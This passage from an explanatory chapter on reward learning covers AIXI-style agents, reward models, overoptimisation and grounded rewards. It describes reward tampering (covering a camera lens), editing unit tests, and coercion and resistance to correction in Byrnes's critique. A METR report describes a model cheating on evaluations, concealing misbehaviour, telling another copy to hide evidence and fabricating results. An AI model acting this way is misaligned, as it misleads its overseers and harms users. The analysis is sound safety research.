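For any margin $\varepsilon$, Kim and Lee show how to set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability one, its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value from its current situation. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their conditions allow a random action at most once in 1,000 cycles and require at least 1,000 return levels, a horizon of 66 steps and 104 predictors. They note that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, meets this standard when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

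The guarantee requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's predictors must include the true distribution of the returns its behavior produces, and that behavior depends on the predictors. Reflective oracles can satisfy this condition, but they are not computable.

AIQI can also fail when it learns from another agent's history. Suppose completing a long recipe gives a reward of 1, and making a snack always gives 0.2. If the previous cook finished only 10% of the recipes it started, AIQI learns to expect a reward of about 0.1 from starting the recipe, so it makes the snack, even though it could have completed the recipe itself. Kim and Lee prove a general result of this kind. AIXI avoids the problem in their example because it can predict what would happen if it completed the recipe.

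AIQI has no explicit hypothesis about whether its reward comes from a display or from the camera pointed at it, but the guarantee can still require it to tamper when tampering yields more reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, while covering the lens earns nothing for one cycle and then 1 per cycle. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best possible value is 0.9. An agent that kept working honestly would fall short by 0.3, which exceeds the margin of 0.1. AIQI would therefore eventually have to start tampering if its predictors meet the grain-of-truth condition in this environment. Its random actions allow it to discover the higher returns without first forming a hypothesis about the camera.

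#### The experiments

Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context trees. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW in biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI-CTW earned more reward in the same computing time in all three, because it doesn't have to sample possible futures before each move.

MC-AIXI-CTW did little planning in the comparison. It sampled 200 futures per move in rock-paper-scissors, whereas Veness and colleagues had used 5,000 to get near-optimal play. Kim and Lee accept that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation. AIQI-CTW used $N = H$, without the extra predictors that the theorem requires, so the experiments don't directly test the guarantee. Both agents received rewards from the same hand-written rules.

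### Neural networks as universal predictors

A neural network could replace the context trees. Genewein and colleagues cite 2024 work by Grau-Moya and colleagues as showing that a large network trained to predict could, in principle, approach the universal limit. The network is trained to minimise log loss, which is $-\log p$ when the network gave probability $p$ to what happened.

Training a network to predict sequences can produce Bayesian predictions without an explicit list of hypotheses. Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. After one head, the probability that the sequence came from the first coin is 0.9, so the probability of another head is $0.9 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.82$. The network gets the lowest average loss by predicting 0.82, so training pushes it toward that answer.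 If random programs on a universal machine produced the sequences instead, training would push the network toward Solomonoff's predictions.

Real networks have limited size and training, so they may stay far from this ideal. To turn such a predictor into an agent, Genewein and colleagues suggest adding explicit planning and decision-making, following AIXI's design. The planner would still need a goal, because log loss only measures how well the network predicts, and in AIXI that goal is again a reward from outside.

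### What would it take to change the goal?

| Agent | In place of the universal prior | In place of exact planning | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | Proofs about value under that prior | Running all short, fast programs | Reward in the percept |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Context trees | Sampled futures | Reward bits in the percept |
| Gridworld reward-seeker | Hand-built maze models | Sampled futures | Reward in the percept |
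| Gridworld knowledge-seekers | Hand-built maze models | Sampled futures | The agent's own beliefs |
| Self-AIXI | Nothing; it keeps a mixture of environments | Predictions of its own actions | Reward in the percept |
| AIQI | A mixture of return predictors | Comparing predicted returns | Reward in the percept |
| Neural predictor | A trained network | Needs a separate planner | Needs a separate goal |

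The knowledge-seekers show that computable agents can run without an external goal signal. None of the agents in the table is a value learner, which would treat reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. MC-AIXI-CTW samples whole futures, and a program could score each one with Dewey's average over candidate utility functions instead of adding up the reward bits, so the planning method is not the main obstacle to building a value learner. Someone would still have to choose the candidates and write the rule that connects them to evidence.

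The choice of predictor limits which goals the designers can write. A context tree contains only counts of bits, and nothing in it represents a ghost or a piece of cheese. In the gridworld's location model, every hypothesis specifies which tile holds the dispenser, so the designers could make standing on that tile the goal. If they added hypotheses in which something else could trigger a payout, an agent with this goal would have no reason to trigger a payout that way. The designers can easily refer to the dispenser because they wrote all 100 hypotheses themselves, but an agent limited to that list could not learn about a maze they had not foreseen.

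## Do systems trained today learn their reward from the world?

Mostly, they don't. Developers of a large language model first train a network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions, writing code and carrying out tasks. The reward in the second stage usually comes from a model fitted to people's choices, a program that checks the answer, or another language model that grades it. Some of these rewards are learned, but the system in training still receives its reward as a number that has already been computed, as AIXI does.

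### Reward models fitted to human comparisons

A person looks at two responses and picks the better one. A neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, called the reward model, gives each response a score $R_\theta$. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B))}}$$

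If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being chosen. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. This loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B, so picking B leads training to adjust the network strongly, raising B's score and lowering A's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 103 and 101 fit as well as 3 and 1.

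A reward model learns from people's comparisons how to score responses that nobody has compared. Developers supply the comparisons and a formula relating choices to values, which assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose what they value more but sometimes don't. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same formula, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behavior alone can't confirm this assumption. The people making the choices take the place of the external utility oracle, and the trained reward model then stands in for them. Further training adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, but doesn't require it to treat the score as evidence of what those people want.

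*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes how learning reward from people's choices can fail even when they choose carefully. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people compared short clips of an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The method assumed that people judged each clip only by the rewards earned within it. But people also care about what a clip leads to, so the fitted model treated reaching the top of the ladder as valuable in itself, and the trained agent climbed to the top and stayed there.

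A small error of this kind can produce the worst possible behavior. Van Roy gives an example with three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state, where it usually spends a long time before it can try again. Suppose $M$ is 20 and a full round takes 100 steps on average. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1, the two policies compare as follows:

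| Policy | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to the goal | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the intermediate state, although no policy has a lower true reward. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its rewards plus the estimated value $V(s_T)$ of the state in which it ends:

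$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

This lets the model account for people liking to see the agent climb the ladder, without making the ladder a goal. The model can learn both $r$ and $V$ from comparisons, but it still depends on an assumption about how people choose.

### Programs that check the answer

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

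AlphaProof learned how to find proofs, but its developers supplied the rule for what counts as a proof. The proof checker almost always correctly determines whether a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Someone still has to choose the statements and translate them correctly from ordinary mathematics.

Unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected result, are a weaker check of correctness. If the tests for a sorting program cover only ten lists, the reward rule is incomplete, and a program that looks up the ten correct answers in a table would pass without sorting anything. A system that can also edit the tests can change the rule itself by replacing them with code that always reports success.

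Silver and Sutton quote the Chinese company DeepSeek's description of its training for mathematics: "we simply provide it with the right incentives". The system then develops its own methods of solving problems. This is an advance over imitating human solutions, but the developers still provide the incentives.

### Models that grade against written rules

For many useful tasks, no program can check the result. Developers can instead write down what a good answer should contain and have another language model grade responses against that list, called a rubric. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give three points for the right dose, two for warning about a dangerous interaction and one for plain language. A response in plain language that includes the warning but gives the wrong dose would get three points out of six.

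In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write principles and a model gives feedback on how well behavior follows them. The model has learned from text what words such as "dangerous" usually mean, so developers don't have to define every term in code. This makes the ontology identification problem easier in practice, since a principle can refer to a medicine instead of a pattern of bits. But the model normally evaluates the response rather than what happens to a patient who follows it.

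Models can also help people judge long sequences of behavior. Van Roy describes a method in which an AI chooses between two sequences and gives a short reason, so a person only has to agree or disagree. This takes less effort than comparing the sequences directly, but the person depends on the AI to point out what matters.

| Source of reward | What is learned | What people supply | What takes the oracle's place |
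|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Scores for new responses | Comparisons and a model of choice | The people comparing, then the fitted network |
| Automatic check | How to pass the check | The checking program and the tasks | The program |
| Grading by a model | How to apply words to new cases | Principles or a rubric | The grader and its instructions |

### How learned rewards fail under optimisation

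A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of responses, and it is most accurate on responses similar to those. Training the language model to score higher moves it toward responses that are less similar. Some of these score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising against a learned reward model. They used one reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judges, trained smaller "proxy" models on its choices, and optimised against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

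*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the law in terms of $K$, a limit on how far the trained model's responses may diverge from those of the starting model. The gold reward at first grows like $\sqrt{K}$, and beyond some point $K^*$ it falls. A simple curve with this shape is

$$R(K) = \sqrt{K} - 0.1K.$$

It reaches 1.6 at $K = 4$, peaks at 2.5 at $K = 25$, and falls back to 0 at $K = 100$, so a developer who allowed that much divergence would gain nothing over the starting model. The real curve depends on how many comparisons were used to build the proxy. The question in the 2026 paper is therefore how large $K$ should be for a given number of comparisons.

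Fresh comparisons help because people can judge the new responses that the reward model overrates. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that repeated retraining on updated feedback slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time. The survey hypothesises that this problem comes from compression, in which an evaluator reduces a response to a few features and strong optimisation finds changes that those features don't capture. This fits the unit-test example, where the question of whether a program can sort is reduced to ten test results.

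More informative feedback can also make a reward model harder to exploit. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares two proxies for an expert model that scored responses and wrote comments on them. One proxy was trained to reproduce the full feedback and the other to predict only the scores. The score-only proxy was significantly less robust, and training overoptimised it within 200 reinforcement learning steps in every iteration. Updating it with new expert feedback restored its agreement with the expert, but it soon failed again.

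The same researchers looked for a way to predict such failures without running the training. They compared how the expert and the proxy rate each response relative to others for the same prompt. If these relative ratings are positively correlated, training on the proxy should at first raise the expert's score. Comparing raw scores can mislead because both models might rate answers about chemistry above poems, even if the proxy doesn't rate good chemistry answers above bad ones.

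The 2022 experiments and this one both used another model as the standard of truth. Researchers can collect millions of judgments from such a model, which makes the failure easy to measure, but the measurement leaves out that model's own mistakes about what people want.

A 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues suggests why no imperfect reward is safe under unlimited optimisation. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value never lowers the expected true reward. Over all policies, including random ones, no proxy has this property unless one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy in the same way. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly. But a policy with a 52% chance of the best outcome and a 48% chance of the worst has an expected proxy score of 0.52, while a policy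 that always gets the middle outcome scores 0.5. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score but lowers the expected true reward from 0.6 to 0.52. The theorem doesn't imply that the loss will be large or that training will lead to it.

### Cheating by recent models

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered it in June 2026 while trying to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a task takes a human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. METR counted a success as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the evaluation or used forbidden strategies to achieve it.

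On METR's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model that METR had evaluated. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

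| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Every task had an automatic score, but people still had to decide which scores reflected what the designers intended, and that decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

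OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to the trade publication R&D World. METR adds that the model sometimes concealed misbehavior, and that incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. Misunderstood instructions would explain some of the cheating but don't easily explain the concealment.

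These cases show that a capable model will sometimes pursue a passing score in ways its instructions forbid, but they don't show that it wants reward. METR tested the finished model, which received no training reward during the tests. Training may have strengthened habits that once earned reward, such as looking for the test file, as Turner's account would predict. Or the model may represent "whatever the grader accepts" as its goal. Either would produce the same exploits. METR also thinks that prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, and it focused on capabilities rather than motives.

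METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and reported the bad behavior. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Penalizing detected cheating encourages both honest work and cheating that the monitor misses. METR conducted the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

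### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton argue that most current rewards are assigned before anyone has seen the result, as if an expert judged a cake by reading its recipe. They call this "prejudgement" and think it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover a better strategy if the expert doesn't recognise it as better. A "grounded" reward would instead depend on what happened, such as how someone who ate the cake rated it.

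"Welcome to the Era of Experience" lists many signals that could serve as rewards, including exam results, profit, energy use, carbon dioxide levels and pain. An assistant trained on a single signal couldn't pursue whatever goal a user chose, so the paper proposes that a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might use exam results.

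The user's feedback then adjusts the network. Let $x_t$ be the measured signals at step $t$, $m_t$ the user's messages and $F$ the user's reported satisfaction. One way to write the proposal is

$$r_t = f_\theta(x_t, m_t), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[F].$$

The agent chooses its policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise the grounded reward, while a slower process chooses the parameters $\theta$ that lead to the most user satisfaction. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward at first depends only on steps. The assistant persuades its user to walk 20,000 steps a day, and her satisfaction falls from 8 to 4 because her knee hurts. The slower process would then give less weight to steps and more to sleep or pain. A few satisfaction reports from her could guide much of the learning from measurements.

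Silver and Sutton consider this a safety advantage over a fixed reward. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, but accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also say that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

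### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but argues that this reward scheme would make it dangerous. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach her tracker to a paint shaker or force her to exercise. An agent rewarded for her Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner.

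Including human feedback gives the agent another signal to exploit. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system that understood people's distress and happiness would change its behavior when it upset them. Byrnes answers that the agent could also get more signs of happiness by coercing or altering people. He then imagines that the slower process that adjusts the reward does so by choosing weights for 100 measurements. If every combination of weights leads a capable agent to dangerous behavior, a better method of choosing among them doesn't help.

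He expects trial and error to work for a long time, with developers changing the reward and retraining the agent when they notice a problem. This stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its intentions. He adds that an agent may act on its learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward. People do this when they avoid an addictive drug that their brains would reward, and some take medication that blocks the reward. An agent that likewise protected its present goals could resist a change to its reward function.

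Limiting the agent to short-term rewards, as BoMAI does, would reduce the danger, but Byrnes points out that it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He thinks that a safe reward function probably exists, since some people are both capable and kind, but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes responded there. The chapter's own answer is that people can correct a bad reward gradually. The disagreement is therefore about whether people notice the problem while they can still change the agent. Experience so far doesn't settle this. In an April 2025 reply to a comment on his post, Byrnes called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model a minor training problem that companies would probably fix very soon. GPT-5.6 Sol's record a year later suggests that even the early, correctable cases are harder to fix than he expected. But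 developers and evaluators detected the cheating, and the model did not prevent them from reporting it.

### Does the proposal learn what to value?

The fitness assistant does learn something about its user's preferences. It may discover that she cares more about sleep than steps without anyone having programmed this. Her judgment is better informed than an expert's forecast because she has felt the consequences she reports. A grounded reward therefore removes one requirement on the external utility oracle, that it know in advance what an action will do.

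Someone still has to choose the measurements, decide how to record satisfaction, and write the rule that turns it into changes in the reward. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) objects that Silver and Sutton don't specify which observations should become rewards, or which should prevail when two conflict. They would presumably let the user's feedback settle such conflicts, which makes her satisfaction the final standard. But she can't report on laundry she can't see behind the door, harm that appears years later, or how her assistant's actions affected the neighbours.

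The choice of measurements matters most when the agent can fake some of them. Suppose honest coaching gives a score of 0.6 on everything the tracker records and 0.5 on a fitness test at a clinic. Faking the tracker data gives 1 on the tracker and 0.2 at the clinic, because the user stops exercising. With weight $x$ on the clinic's test, honest coaching earns more if

$$0.5x + 0.6(1 - x) > 0.2x + (1 - x),$$

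which holds when $x$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the reward used only tracker data, faking would win under every weighting, as Byrnes argues. His argument is weaker if at least one good measurement stays out of the agent's reach. But the designers have to know which measurement that is, and a more capable agent might find a way to influence the clinic too.

User feedback could reveal the right weight if the user noticed that she wasn't getting fitter. But if the agent's final aim is a high satisfaction score, it has as much reason to influence her report as to fake her steps. To treat the report as evidence of her real interests, the agent would need something like Dewey's rule, including a way to judge which reports count when it has flattered or frightened her. Silver and Sutton don't supply such a rule. Their proposal lets the agent learn which measurements correlate with satisfaction,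 but people still decide that satisfaction is what counts and how to measure it.
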